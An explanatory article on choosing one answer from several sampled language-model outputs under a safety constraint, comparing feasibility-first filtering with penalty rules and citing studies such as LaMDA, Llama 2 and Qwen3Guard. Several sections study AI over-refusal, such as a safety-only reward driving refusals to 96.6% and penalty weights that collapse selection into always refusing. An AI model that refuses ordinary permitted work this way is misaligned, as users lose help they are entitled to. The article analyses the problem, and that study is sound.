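# Strict Priority or Penalty: Handling Safety Constraints When Selecting Model Outputs

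## Choosing one answer from several under a safety constraint

A language model samples each word or fragment of a word from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Many systems draw several answers to one prompt, compare them and return one. If some of the answers may be harmful, the system has to consider both how good each answer is and how likely it is to be unsafe, and it is not obvious how to weigh risk against quality. The system might rule out every answer above a certain level of risk, or it might accept a little risk if the answer is very good. These two policies often return the same answer, but they differ when the estimates of risk are wrong or when hardly any of the answers are safe.

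### Best-of-N and the quality score

The N answers drawn for one prompt form the candidate pool. The simplest rule for choosing among them is best-of-N, which returns the answer with the highest score. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), the system draws the N answers independently from the language model and scores each with a reward model.

A reward model is a second network that assigns each answer a quality score, q. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. In the standard statistical model of such comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. A one-point lead corresponds to a preference about 73% of the time, and a 2.5-point lead to about 92%. The score has no natural zero, and a 9 from one reward model need not mean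 the same as a 9 from another.

Developers first used reward models in training, adjusting the language model until its answers scored well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes Best-of-N as using the reward model to rerank answers without changing the language model. The method is therefore easy to add to almost any model, but it requires generating N answers for every one that a user sees.

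A high score is only a prediction of quality. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, although the chosen answers scored high with the reward model. A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent answer, but also a poor one that the reward model badly overrates, and best-of-N returns whichever scores higher.

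### The safety judge and the cap

Best-of-N excludes a harmful answer only if the reward model happens to give it a low score. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, point out that a method with a single score must either ignore an explicit safety constraint or fold it into the score as a hand-tuned penalty. They keep helpfulness and harm as separate signals, following Safe RLHF, an earlier training method in which one model learns from people's judgments of helpfulness and another from their judgments of harm.

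The second signal comes from a safety judge, a classifier or language model that estimates how likely an answer is to break the safety constraint. Its estimate for one answer is the judged risk, s, from 0 to 1. Some judges are purpose-built classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Safety Game*, get by with less. They ask the language model itself whether a candidate is potentially harmful or against policy, read off the probabilities of the replies YES and NO, and compute the share that goes to YES:

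s = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

(Their selection rule then works with the logarithm of this share.)

The operator sets a cap, τ, the highest judged risk that an answer may have and still pass. An answer's violation is the amount by which it overshoots:

v = max(0, s − τ)

An answer with v = 0 is judged feasible. Some systems score safety instead of risk, which only reverses the scale, so requiring a safety score of at least 0.95 is the same as capping risk at 0.05.

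### The ideal problem and the working one

What the operator would like is easy to state. Let Q(y) be the true quality of an answer y. Let G(y) be 1 if y is truly safe, meaning that it meets the real safety criterion whatever the judge's estimate may be, and 0 otherwise. The ideal problem, as Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, formulate it, is:

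maximize Q(y) over all possible answers y, subject to G(y) = 1

The system can observe neither Q nor G. Even in their experiments, where time was no obstacle, Wachi and colleagues had to make do with substitutes. They used one classifier to decide which answers counted as unsafe and another language model to grade quality, and they treated neither as ground truth. A deployed system solves something humbler:

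maximize q(y) over the N answers in the pool, subject to s(y) ≤ τ

Selection uses the reward model's score in place of true quality and the judge's verdict in place of true safety. An answer judged feasible may therefore be unsafe (a false acceptance), and an answer that fails the cap may be safe (a false rejection). Selection is also limited to the pool rather than the set of all answers, so no selection rule can return an answer that the model never drew.

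In this formulation an answer is either safe or unsafe, but its judged risk s varies by degree. If the judge is well calibrated, about 16 in every 100 answers with s = 0.16 are unsafe. The score does not measure how bad the harm would be, so an answer that insults the reader and one that helps somebody make a poison can have the same judged risk. A small violation therefore means that the judged probability of being unsafe is slightly above the cap, and whether that deserves lenient treatment depends partly on what the constraint is there to prevent.

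The working problem also has no solution when every answer exceeds the cap, and it makes no distinction between answers slightly over the cap and answers far over it.

### Where systems choose from a finite pool

Nguyen and Tran-Thanh call selection from a finite set of candidates the dominant pattern for deploying language models. They include best-of-N, agents choosing tools and actions, and systems that retrieve documents before answering. The claim is broad, but examples are not hard to find.

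Reranking with a safety filter is the simplest case. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers from a Qwen model for each of 893 prompts from benchmarks of harmful requests. They removed the answers that failed Llama Guard and ranked the rest with a reward model. A company that checks its chatbot's replies before release does the same thing on a smaller scale, often with only one candidate answer.

Agents, which are language models that act through tools, face this choice at every step. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes a software agent for which a selector model receives the task, the history so far and N candidate actions, but not the reasoning that led to them. The system runs the selected action and discards the others. The selector in *LCO* (2026) is instructed to pick the safest and most effective of several candidate actions, or to return the index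 −1 if all of them are significantly unsafe. *OSGuard* (2026) instead uses a guardrail model to check a computer-operating agent's proposed actions one at a time before they run, and a blocked action goes back to the agent with a short explanation so that it can propose another. Errors can be more serious for agents than for chatbots, because a user can ignore a bad paragraph but may be unable to restore a deleted folder.

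The same problem arises with constraints other than safety. For a coding agent, ByteDance excluded candidate patches that failed regression tests, which check that existing features still work, and then selected among the rest. Running the code replaces the judge's estimate of whether a candidate meets the constraint.

Applying a safety constraint when selecting an answer is attractive because it requires little access to the model. A small firm that rents a model through an interface cannot retrain it, as Nguyen and Tran-Thanh stress, but it can draw ten answers and choose among them. If its safety policy changes, the firm can change τ the same day.

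### An example pool

A pool of five candidates, with invented numbers and a cap of 0.10, is enough to show where the rules differ.

| Candidate | Quality score q | Judged risk s | Violation v |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 8 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| C | 5.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0.02 | 0 |
| R (a refusal) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a user asks how to produce a strong chemical reaction at home, an example from Nguyen and Tran-Thanh. Their risky answer, which corresponds to A, proposes a mixture of household cleaners that gives off a toxic gas. Their uninformative answer, which corresponds to R, tells the user not to attempt chemistry at home. Their balanced answer suggests baking soda and vinegar and leaves anything more ambitious to a supervised laboratory. It would be near C or D. B is harder to match, but it might be a livelier experiment that is fine for a careful adult with goggles.

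Few people would defend the choice made by either of these two rules. Plain best-of-N returns A, which the judge rates more likely unsafe than safe. Choosing purely by lowest risk returns R, and would return a refusal for almost any prompt if the pool contained one. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh likewise object that ranking on safety alone puts a flat refusal above an answer that is both informative and safe.

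The difficult choice is between B and C. B leads by 2.5 quality points, so on the Bradley–Terry scale people judging only helpfulness would prefer it about 92% of the time. But its judged risk is 0.07 higher and exceeds the cap, while C is under the cap by only 0.01, a smaller difference than most judges can be trusted to measure. How much B's violation matters depends on why the cap was set. If τ expresses a commitment the operator has made to a regulator or the public, B is ruled out regardless of its quality. If somebody chose 0.10 as a round number in roughly the right place, it is harder to justify denying the user a much better answer because its risk is 0.16.

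R is an ordinary member of this pool. The model may have produced it unprompted, or the operator may have added it, as Nguyen and Tran-Thanh do. R is distinct from the fallback, which the system returns when its selection rule approves no candidate. The same refusal could serve as both, but a pool without R still needs a fallback.

### Three families of rule

Constrained optimization, which is much older than language models, is the study of how to find the best solution within given limits, such as the cheapest beam that will still bear its load. The rules used here come chiefly from a branch of it called evolutionary search. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, lists the ingredients of an evolutionary algorithm: an initial population of trial solutions, usually random; a fitness function that rates them; a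 procedure that selects parents; and operators that combine and alter the parents to make the next generation. He also notes that these algorithms are unconstrained procedures, a fact their users tend to disregard. Unless the selection step accounts for the limits, evolutionary search, like best-of-N, will produce high-scoring solutions that violate them.

Researchers have answered this in three ways that carry over to a pool of answers:

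- Feasibility-first selection, in the form that Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, gave it, lets any feasible solution beat any infeasible one and consults quality only among the feasible.
- A penalty rule, an idea that Coello Coello traces to Courant in the 1940s, subtracts λ quality points for each unit of violation (or of judged risk) and returns whatever then scores highest.
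- A relaxed rule, such as the ε-level comparison of Takahama and Sakai (2008), in *Constrained Optimization by ε Constrained Differential Evolution with Dynamic ε-Level Control*, treats a violation of up to ε as if it were none.

Constrained best-of-N, which applies best-of-N only to the answers that pass the judge, belongs to the first family. These ideas are old, but Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Decoupling Constraints from Two Directions for Evolutionary Constrained Multi-objective Optimization* that most later algorithms use them as components.

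Many other techniques do not carry over so directly. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues, 2022) also covers methods that repair infeasible solutions and operators that produce only feasible ones. These change the candidates, whereas a selector receives finished answers and can only compare them. Selection most resembles evolutionary search in this comparison step. Deb notes that his rules need a population because they compare solutions with each other, so classical methods that move a single point cannot use them. A pool of candidate answers can serve as that population.

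The analogy fails in two places, and both affect how far results from engineering apply to language models. First, an engineer who computes the stress in a proposed beam usually knows how far it exceeds the limit, to the extent that the physical model is right, while a selector has only a judge's guess at how badly an answer violates the constraint. Second, an infeasible solution can be worth keeping in evolutionary search because its descendants may be feasible and better than anything yet found, and the engineer never has to build the infeasible one. A selector chooses only once, and its choice goes straight to the user.

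## Feasibility first: discard what fails, then rank the rest

Feasibility-first selection settles the choice between B and C in the example pool without weighing risk against quality. B exceeds the cap and C does not, so C wins, and B's 2.5-point lead never enters the comparison. Deb set out the rule for genetic algorithms, a kind of evolutionary search. His algorithm selects parents by tournament, which means that it picks two solutions at random, compares them and keeps the better one. Three rules, which he credits to a personal communication from David Goldberg in 1992, cover every comparison:

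1. A feasible solution beats an infeasible one.
2. Of two feasible solutions, the one with the better objective value wins.
3. Of two infeasible solutions, the one with the smaller violation wins.

For a pool of answers, the objective value is the quality score q, and the violation is v.

### Why the three rules form one order

A lexicographic order compares items on one criterion and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. Deb's rules are almost identical to a lexicographic order that sorts answers by violation, lowest first, and then by quality, highest first. Every feasible answer has v = 0, so it ranks above any infeasible answer (rule 1). Two feasible answers tie on violation, so the one with higher quality ranks first (rule 2). Two infeasible answers almost always have different violations, so the one with the lower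 violation ranks first, regardless of quality (rule 3). The only difference arises when two infeasible answers have exactly the same violation. A lexicographic order would then compare their quality, while Deb's third rule leaves them tied.

The rules rank the example pool in the order C, D, R, B, A. The refusal R, with a quality of 1, ranks above B, with a quality of 8. If the model had not drawn C or D, the system would return R.

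### Why Deb avoided penalty weights

Most genetic algorithms of the 1990s handled constraints with a penalty: they added a weight times the constraint violation to each solution's cost. Deb used a standard engineering problem, the design of a welded beam, to show how much the results depend on the weight. The design has four dimensions and five constraints, and the cheapest design in the literature costs 2.38. He ran the algorithm 50 times for each of several weights. With a weight of 1, three runs came within 10% of the best cost, but 13 never found a feasible design in about 40,000 evaluations. With large weights, all 50 runs found feasible designs, but the best design from most runs cost over 50% more than the optimum, because the search settled near the first feasible design it found.

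A penalty needs a weight because violation and cost are in different units, but Deb's rules need no weight, since no comparison uses both. He argues that ignoring the cost of an infeasible design is also practical, because an engineer who knows a beam will fail does not bother to price it. Similarly, a system that selects answers can save work by running the reward model only on candidates that pass the judge.

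Deb tested the rules on nine problems, with 50 runs for each version of the algorithm. In the first problem, only about 0.7% of the search space is feasible. An earlier method by Powell and Skolnick, which also puts feasible solutions first but keeps a penalty weight, found nothing feasible in 11 of 50 runs when the weight was 1. The same algorithm with Deb's rules found a feasible solution every time. On the welded beam problem, all 50 runs of his best version came within 0.1% of the optimal cost.

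Other changes account for much of the beam result. The successful runs represented designs as real numbers instead of strings of bits, and they used a mutation operator. When Deb applied his rules with the old bit strings, no run came within 50% of the best cost, which is worse than the best of the penalty runs. On the second test problem, Powell and Skolnick's method did about as well as his once its weight was large. The tests are therefore better evidence that the rules remove the need to tune a penalty weight than that they find better solutions. A selector does no searching, so not having to tune a weight is the relevant benefit for selection.

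### Ranking the failures or rejecting them all

Wachi and colleagues describe filtering and then ranking as the typical way to combine a safety model with a reward model. Their constrained best-of-N abstains if no answer passes the judge. If at least one passes, it makes the same choice as Deb's rules.

Deb's rules and outright rejection differ when all the candidates fail. If the pool held only A and B, Deb's rules would rank B first, because its violation is 0.06 and A's is 0.50. Outright rejection would discard both without ranking them. Deb wanted the ranking to steer later generations towards the feasible region. That reason applies to a selector only if the system then revises the rejected answers. Ranking B above A does not settle whether the user should see B.

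Training methods with a hard gate lose the same information. In *SafeCtrl-RL* (2026), an agent learns to adjust a dialogue model's prompts using a reward that combines quality and safety. If the lowest of the critical safety scores falls below a threshold, the reward becomes zero, so higher quality cannot make up for an unsafe answer. But a near miss and a gross violation both receive zero, so the reward does not show which was closer to passing.

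### Pure priority and priority with a cap

"Safety comes first" can describe two different rules. Pure priority minimizes judged risk itself and uses quality only to break ties. It orders answers by (s, q) and returns R from the example pool. Priority with a cap orders them by violation, then quality, (v, q), and returns C. Deb's rules use a cap, because his violation measure is zero for every feasible solution.

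Pure priority gives quality almost no influence because exact ties are rare. If a judge gives one answer a risk of 0.0213 and another 0.0214, pure priority returns the first even if the second is far more useful. If the risks of ten answers are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and the judge reports two decimal places, two or more answers tie for the lowest risk only about 5% of the time. That falls to about 0.5% with three decimal places and to zero with a continuous estimate. Real judges give many answers risks close to zero, which makes ties more common, but whether they occur then depends on how the software rounds.

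A cap is meant to give every answer with a risk between 0 and τ the same violation, zero, so that these answers are ranked by quality. In the example pool, C, D and R tie at zero, and C ranks first because it has the highest quality. Above the cap, violations differ, so quality no longer affects the ranking.

Moving the cap changes the choice in steps:

| Cap τ | Answer returned |
|---|---|
| 0 to just under 0.02 | R |
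| 0.02 to just under 0.09 | D |
| 0.09 to just under 0.16 | C |
| 0.16 to just under 0.60 | B |
| 0.60 or higher | A |

At τ = 0 the rule is pure priority, and at τ = 1 it is plain best-of-N. An operator who adopts feasibility-first selection therefore still has to choose the cap τ, which almost entirely determines how cautious the system will be.

Training experiments show what can happen when safety is the only goal. For *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a small language model with a reward of 1 if a guard model judged its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. On a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The team then tried a reward in tiers: at most −10 for an unsafe answer, at most −5 for a refusal, and otherwise the score of a helpfulness model. Refusals fell to 5.3%. (These figures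 are for the model without extended reasoning; with it, the pattern was the same.)

The tiered reward produced fewer safe answers than the safety-only reward, though the size of the gap depends on the judge. WildGuard, a classifier not used in training, rated 98.1% of the answers safe under the tiered reward and 100% under the safety-only reward. A much larger Qwen model, used as a second judge, rated 86.5% and 99.7% safe. The tiered reward also doesn't give safety strict priority, because a safe answer with a helpfulness score of −12 earns less than an unsafe one at −10.

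A reward in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) comes closer to a cap. For harmful prompts, a moderation service scores the answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1 on several topics. The answer earns the full reward of 1 if its highest score is below 0.1, and 1 minus that score otherwise. The reward is the same whether the highest score is 0.08 or 0.01, which removes one incentive to refuse everything.

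### Debreu's theorem and why a finite pool escapes it

Economists studying consumer choice usually represent preferences by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better options. In 1954 Gérard Debreu showed that no utility function can represent a lexicographic order over a continuum of options. His proof, given in a footnote, is short but not easy, according to the teaching page *Chapter 1, Consumer Theory*.

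The version in Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, is easier to follow. Translated to answers under pure priority, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a function u(s, q) represents the order, with risk able to take any value from 0 to 1.
2. At each risk level s, compare an answer of quality 1 with an answer of quality 2. The better one must have the higher utility, so u(s, 1) and u(s, 2) mark the ends of an interval on the number line.
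3. At any lower risk level, both answers beat both of these, so their interval lies entirely above this one. No two intervals overlap.
4. Every interval contains a rational number, and since the intervals do not overlap, each contains a different one.
5. There are uncountably many risk levels but only countably many rational numbers, which is a contradiction.

A single score that reproduced pure priority would need a separate interval of the number line for quality at each level of risk. Risk on a continuum has uncountably many levels, but the number line has room for only countably many non-overlapping intervals. So no formula that combines risk and quality into one number can reproduce pure priority over the whole continuum.

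Despite the theorem, a system can still score any actual pool of answers, because the pool is finite and *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014) notes that a utility function exists for any countable set of options. The system can sort the five example answers and number them from 5 down to 1. The set of all risks and scores that a computer can represent is also finite, so in principle one fixed formula could cover every possible pool. However, a penalty that reproduces priority may need a very large weight.

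Deb's own rules avoid the difficulty even on a continuum, because they never use quality to separate two infeasible solutions. He gives a single score that reproduces them. With the signs reversed so that higher is better, it is:

score = q, if the answer is feasible

score = q_min − v, if it is not

Here q_min is the lowest quality among the feasible answers in the pool, or zero if there are none. In the example, q_min is 1, from the refusal, so B scores 0.94 and A scores 0.50, both below R. These scores can only be compared within the same pool. If the model had not drawn R, q_min would be 4 and the same answer B would score 3.94. Logged scores therefore can't be used to compare one prompt with another.

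### LaMDA and Llama 2

Google's dialogue model LaMDA selected its replies by feasibility first. As *LaMDA* (2022) describes, the system generated several candidate replies, dropped those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, and ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability that a human rater would apply the label. The top candidate became the reply. LaMDA made these predictions itself. After writing a reply, the model read the name of an attribute such as "unsafe" and computed the probability of the desired rating, which required processing only a few more tokens. Crowdworkers had supplied the training labels, and a reply counted as safe if at least two of three raters found no violation of each safety objective.

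In the formula, a three-point gain in interest offsets a one-point loss in sensibleness, but nothing offsets failing the safety threshold. The terms for specificity and interest also guard against bland replies. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on sensibleness, higher than some large dialogue models. The threshold removes only unsafe answers, so if the quality score favors evasions among the rest, the system will still return them.

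Google reported significant gains in safety and quality. These gains cannot all come from the selection rule, because Google also used the same predictors to filter the model's dialogue data from 2.5 million turns to 800,000 and fine-tuned the model on what remained.

Meta applied a related idea in training. For *Llama 2* (2023), it built separate reward models for helpfulness (R_h) and safety (R_s), because the two goals sometimes conflict and a single model may struggle with both. Reinforcement learning then used a combined reward:

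R_c = R_s, if the prompt has a safety tag or R_s < 0.15

R_c = R_h, otherwise

The tag marked prompts that might elicit unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that the 0.15 threshold flagged were unsafe (precision), but it flagged only 55% of the unsafe answers (recall). On an untagged prompt, the unsafe answers it missed would have been scored on their helpfulness.

This combined reward looks like Deb's rules but differs from them in two ways. On tagged prompts, only safety counts, never helpfulness. On other prompts, an unsafe answer can outrank a safe one. For example, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, while a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.10 earns 0.10. (Meta rescaled the rewards before using them, which does not change their order.) A true priority rule would need an offset that put every flagged answer below every unflagged one.

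### Evidence for a threshold over maximal harmlessness

Llama 2 and LaMDA used thresholds without comparing them to making answers as safe as possible. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (Chehade et al., 2025) made that comparison. It starts from satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people often look for an option that is good enough on some criteria instead of the best on all of them. For language models, this means maximizing helpfulness while keeping harmlessness above a threshold.

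A preliminary experiment tested whether a "good enough" threshold makes sense for harmlessness. The researchers drew 20 answers to each prompt from Zephyr-7B, a small open model, using prompts from a public safety dataset. A reward model scored the answers' harmlessness from −36 to 0. The researchers sorted the scores into six bins and asked GPT-4 which answers were harmless. The share judged harmless rose with the score and exceeded 90% for scores above −12. They conclude that pushing the score higher is unnecessary. An operator might disagree, since GPT-4 still judged up to one in ten answers above −12 harmful, and that rate would be too high for instructions on making poison.

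The researchers' main experiment compared their method, SITAlign, with multi-objective decoding, which maximizes a weighted combination of the goals. Both steer the model as it writes each token. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's, and a method's score was how often it won or tied. The researchers set the harmlessness threshold at the level that gave a 50% win-tie rate. SITAlign then beat multi-objective decoding by 22.3% on helpfulness but scored lower on harmlessness.

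Raising the threshold improved harmlessness slightly before it leveled off, while helpfulness fell. This is the study's best evidence for stopping at a threshold, because the last increases in harmlessness were small and reduced helpfulness. The 22.3% margin is weaker evidence. SITAlign gained helpfulness and lost harmlessness, and a weighted combination with a smaller weight on harmlessness might have done the same. SITAlign also applies its threshold to the expected harmlessness score at each step, so a single answer can still fall below it. The experiment therefore supports stopping at a threshold, but it did not test the filter that discards each failing answer.

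*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar plateau in models that reason about images and text. Above the threshold, GPT-4 judged about 90% of responses safe, with diminishing returns beyond it. The method monitors the model's reasoning and inserts "Wait, think safely" only when a step scores below the threshold. For one model, attacks succeeded 63.33% of the time without the method and 5.74% with it. In another comparison, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell only from 65.20% to 65.00%. The two studies share an author and both use GPT-4 to judge safety, so the second is only partly independent support for the first.

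### The case for strict priority

The best argument for the rule is that nobody has to decide how many quality points a given amount of risk is worth. Few operators could defend such a number, and one that suits the current reward model may be far too large or small for the next, because reward models differ in scale. Feasibility-first selection uses only the order of the reward scores, so if a new reward model doubles them all, the choice stays the same, whereas a penalty weight would have to double too. The safety judge's scale still matters, so a new judge may need a new cap.

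For the same reason, an inflated quality score does not help an answer that fails the safety constraint. If the reward model gave A a score of 50 instead of 9, A would still lose to R. Under a penalty, a large enough overestimate by the reward model can outweigh any finite weight on risk.

The rule is also easy to audit. A reviewer can confirm from a log that every returned answer had a judged risk of at most τ, without knowing anything about the reward model. Rejections are easy to explain too. B was rejected because its judged risk of 0.16 is above the limit of 0.10. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) proves a comparable guarantee for a filter that works token by token and permits only tokens that keep the answer's expected safety at or above a floor. Every partial answer that the filtered model can reach meets the floor, and expected safety is never lower than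 without the filter. Such guarantees depend on accurate estimates, because an unsafe answer that is wrongly judged safe also passes the audit.

### The objection that margins matter

One objection to strict priority is that it ignores how far an answer's risk is from the cap. Suppose two answers pass, one with a risk of 0.001 and a quality of 5.5, the other with a risk of 0.099 and a quality of 5.6. The rule returns the riskier one because its quality is 0.1 points higher, which on the Bradley–Terry scale means that people would prefer it only about 52% of the time. If the judge is well calibrated, a thousand such choices would produce about 98 more unsafe answers than choosing the safer one each time. The rule also rejects an excellent answer with a risk of 0.101, just above the cap, in favor of a flat refusal.

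Ignoring differences in judged risk among answers that pass the cap may lose little, because small differences carry little information. Llama 2's safety reward model agreed with human raters on 94.3% of pairs when the raters found one answer significantly better, but on only 55.3% when they found the difference negligible or were unsure. If a judge does little better than chance on close pairs, there is no strong reason to prefer a judged risk of 0.04 to one of 0.06. When the difference is larger, a low cap still limits the added risk, since ignoring differences among passing answers can raise the judged risk of the returned answer by at most the cap, τ. An operator who finds that too much can lower the cap or use judged risk to choose between answers of nearly equal quality.

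The reply works less well for answers just above the cap. If the judge cannot reliably tell 0.09 from 0.11, chance largely decides which of two similar answers survives, and the system may give up any amount of quality as a result. Defenders can say that any firm limit has this drawback. That is a good answer when the cap reflects a real commitment, but a weak one when it was only a rough guess. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) takes a more graded approach to training, in which content with a safety score of zero earns no reward however helpful it is, but a low score above zero only reduces the reward.

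## Penalties: subtracting a price for violation

Feasibility-first selection discards any answer whose judged risk is over the cap, no matter how far over. A penalty rule instead lowers B's score a little and A's score a lot, but the operator has to choose the penalty weight λ, the number of quality points subtracted per unit of risk.

People use the word "penalty" for two different scores. The rectified penalty charges only for the part of an answer's risk that exceeds the cap:

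score = q − λv

The linear price charges for all of the risk:

score = q − λs

Textbooks usually write the score with a linear penalty as q − λ(s − τ), the Lagrangian of the constrained problem. This form adds the same λτ to every answer's score, so it does not change which answer scores highest. The cap τ therefore affects the selection only if the operator uses it to choose λ.

### What each score returns

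With λ = 10, both scores return B from the example pool. The rectified penalty leaves B with 7.4 points and C with 5.5, and the linear price leaves them with 6.4 and 4.6. At higher weights the two scores disagree:

| Penalty weight λ | Rectified penalty returns | Linear price returns |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.27 | A | A |
| 2.27 to 28.6 | B | B |
| 28.6 to 41.7 | B | D |
| 41.7 to 150 | C | D |
| Above 150 | C | R |

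Each boundary is the weight at which two answers tie. A has one more quality point and 0.44 more risk than B, so they tie at a weight of 1/0.44, or about 2.27. Both answers exceed the cap, so their violations also differ by 0.44 and the two scores give the same boundary.

The two penalties treat outputs below the cap differently. The rectified penalty subtracts nothing from C's score but penalizes B for its violation of 0.06, so C overtakes B at λ = 2.5/0.06, or about 41.7, and stays ahead however large λ becomes. The linear penalty still penalizes C for its risk of 0.09 and D for its risk of 0.02, so the refusal overtakes D at λ = 3/0.02 = 150.

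A very large weight turns the rectified penalty into feasibility-first selection, but turns the linear penalty into pure priority. An operator who keeps increasing the weight on a linear penalty as a precaution will end up with a system that refuses.

At moderate weights, the linear penalty is better justified than the rectified one. Suppose the judge is well calibrated and an unsafe answer does as much damage as losing H quality points. Then q − Hs is the expected value of returning the answer. With H = 20, B is worth 8 − 3.2 = 4.8 and C is worth 3.7, so B is the better choice regardless of the cap. The rectified penalty can't be derived this way, because it adds no penalty for a risk of 0.09 and treats a risk of 0.16 as if it were 0.06. Starting the penalty at the cap makes sense only if the cap itself matters, for example because it is a target the operator has promised to meet approximately.

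The expected-value argument depends on H, which is hard to determine because quality points measure how often people prefer one answer to another, not how much good an answer does.

### An answer that no linear price selects

C never appears in the right-hand column of the table, although no other candidate has both higher quality and lower risk. This is because, on a graph of quality (vertical) against judged risk (horizontal), answers with the same linear score lie on a straight line of slope λ. The winner lies on the highest such line that touches the pool, so only answers on the upper edge of the pool can win.

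No penalty weight selects C, because C needs a weight above 35.7 to beat B, but D beats C at any weight above 21.4. At C's risk of 0.09, the line joining D and B reaches a quality of 6, while C's quality is 5.5. In multi-objective optimization, such a candidate is called unsupported. If C's quality were 6.2, it would lie above the line, and a weight between 25.7 and 31.4 would select it.

Whether skipping C is a fault depends on whether the limit applies to average risk or to each answer. A system that returned answers like B half the time and answers like D the other half would have an average quality of 6 and an average risk of 0.09, which is better than returning C every time. But if the limit applies to each answer, C is the best answer the system may return, and no value of λ makes a linear penalty select it.

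### When a penalty matches feasibility-first selection

The rectified penalty can return C, and it is easy to work out what weight it needs. Let q* be the highest quality among the feasible answers in a pool. An infeasible answer with quality q and violation v loses to that answer when q − λv < q*, which means:

λ > (q − q*) / v

The penalty makes the same choice as feasibility-first selection if λ exceeds the largest of these ratios among the infeasible answers. In the example, q* is 5.5, so the ratio is 3.5/0.50 = 7 for A and 2.5/0.06, or about 41.7, for B. B, the near miss, therefore determines how large λ must be, even though A is much riskier. Reproducing Deb's whole ranking, in which even the refusal beats B, requires λ above 7/0.06, or about 117.

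A weight that works for this pool can fail when the pool changes. If B's judged risk were 0.101 instead of 0.16, its violation would be 0.001 and the weight would have to exceed 2,500. At a risk of 0.1001, the weight would have to exceed 25,000. Since a violation can be arbitrarily small while the lead in quality stays at 2.5 points, no single λ is large enough for every pool.

In practice, rounding limits how large the penalty weight needs to be. If the judge scores violations to two decimal places and quality runs from 0 to 10, the smallest violation is 0.01 and the largest possible quality lead is 10, so any weight above 1,000 reproduces feasibility-first selection. With three decimal places, the weight must exceed 10,000.

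A fixed penalty for any failure, larger than the whole range of quality scores, would also enforce strict priority. But then the rule would no longer treat narrow failures leniently, which was the reason for using a penalty. An operator who wants strict priority when selecting answers can apply the filter instead. Large weights are more useful in training, where most algorithms need a single number to maximize.

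Exact penalty theory, a standard part of constrained optimization, gives conditions under which a finite weight makes the penalized problem and the constrained problem have the same solution. Roughly, the gain from breaking the constraint must shrink in proportion to the violation. If quality rose smoothly by 10 points for each unit of risk, an answer slightly over the cap would be only slightly better than one at the cap, and any weight above 10 would give the constrained solution. Quality doesn't vary smoothly with risk across separate pieces of text, so two answers can have nearly the same judged risk and very different quality.

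### Certifiable Safe RLHF

A theorem in Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, accepts a small violation in return for a finite weight. Their starting point is Safe RLHF, which trains a language model to maximize its expected reward while keeping its expected cost, as a harm model measures it, at or below a threshold d. Safe RLHF uses the linear score r − λ(c − d), where r is the reward and c the cost, and it keeps adjusting λ during training. Pandit and colleagues object that this makes training unstable and that it guarantees the constraint only on average over the training iterations. They replace it with a rectified penalty and a fixed weight:

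maximize (expected reward) − λ · max(0, expected cost − d)

Their theorem compares the model that maximizes this objective with the best model that meets the constraint. If no reward exceeds R_max in size and λ is at least R_max/ε, the penalized model earns at least as much reward, and its expected cost is at most d + ε. The proof is short:

1. The best constrained model pays no penalty, so its score is simply its reward. The penalized model has at least as high a score, and a penalty can only lower a score, so its reward must be at least as high too.
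2. Suppose the penalized model exceeded the threshold by more than ε. Its penalty would be greater than R_max, so its score would be below zero.
3. The constrained model scores at least zero, which contradicts the assumption that the penalized model has the highest score.

The last step assumes that rewards are never negative, though the theorem bounds only their absolute value. If rewards can range from −R_max to R_max, the same argument requires a penalty weight of 2R_max/ε. This matters because reward models often produce negative scores.

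The theorem is an approximate version of the condition for a finite pool, with ε in place of the smallest violation. As ε approaches zero, the required weight grows without limit. The weights used in practice give weak guarantees. Pandit and colleagues set λ by experiment and do not use R_max. If rewards ran from 0 to 10, a weight of 30 would guarantee only that the expected cost was at most 0.33 above the threshold, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

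Their best-of-N version applies the rectified penalty to each candidate and returns the answer with the highest r − λ · max(0, c − d). If at least one answer in the pool is within the threshold d and λ is at least R_max/ε, the returned answer has a cost of at most d + ε. This bound applies to the individual answer, whereas the training theorem bounds an average.

They add that a method with a fixed Lagrange multiplier offers no such guarantee. That is true of the multipliers such methods usually choose, but a linear penalty with an equally large weight gives the same bound. If it ranks an answer above a safe one, the extra cost times λ cannot exceed the extra reward, which is at most R_max, so the extra cost is at most ε. However, the linear penalty can select a lower-quality answer among those that pass, as when it returns D or R instead of C.

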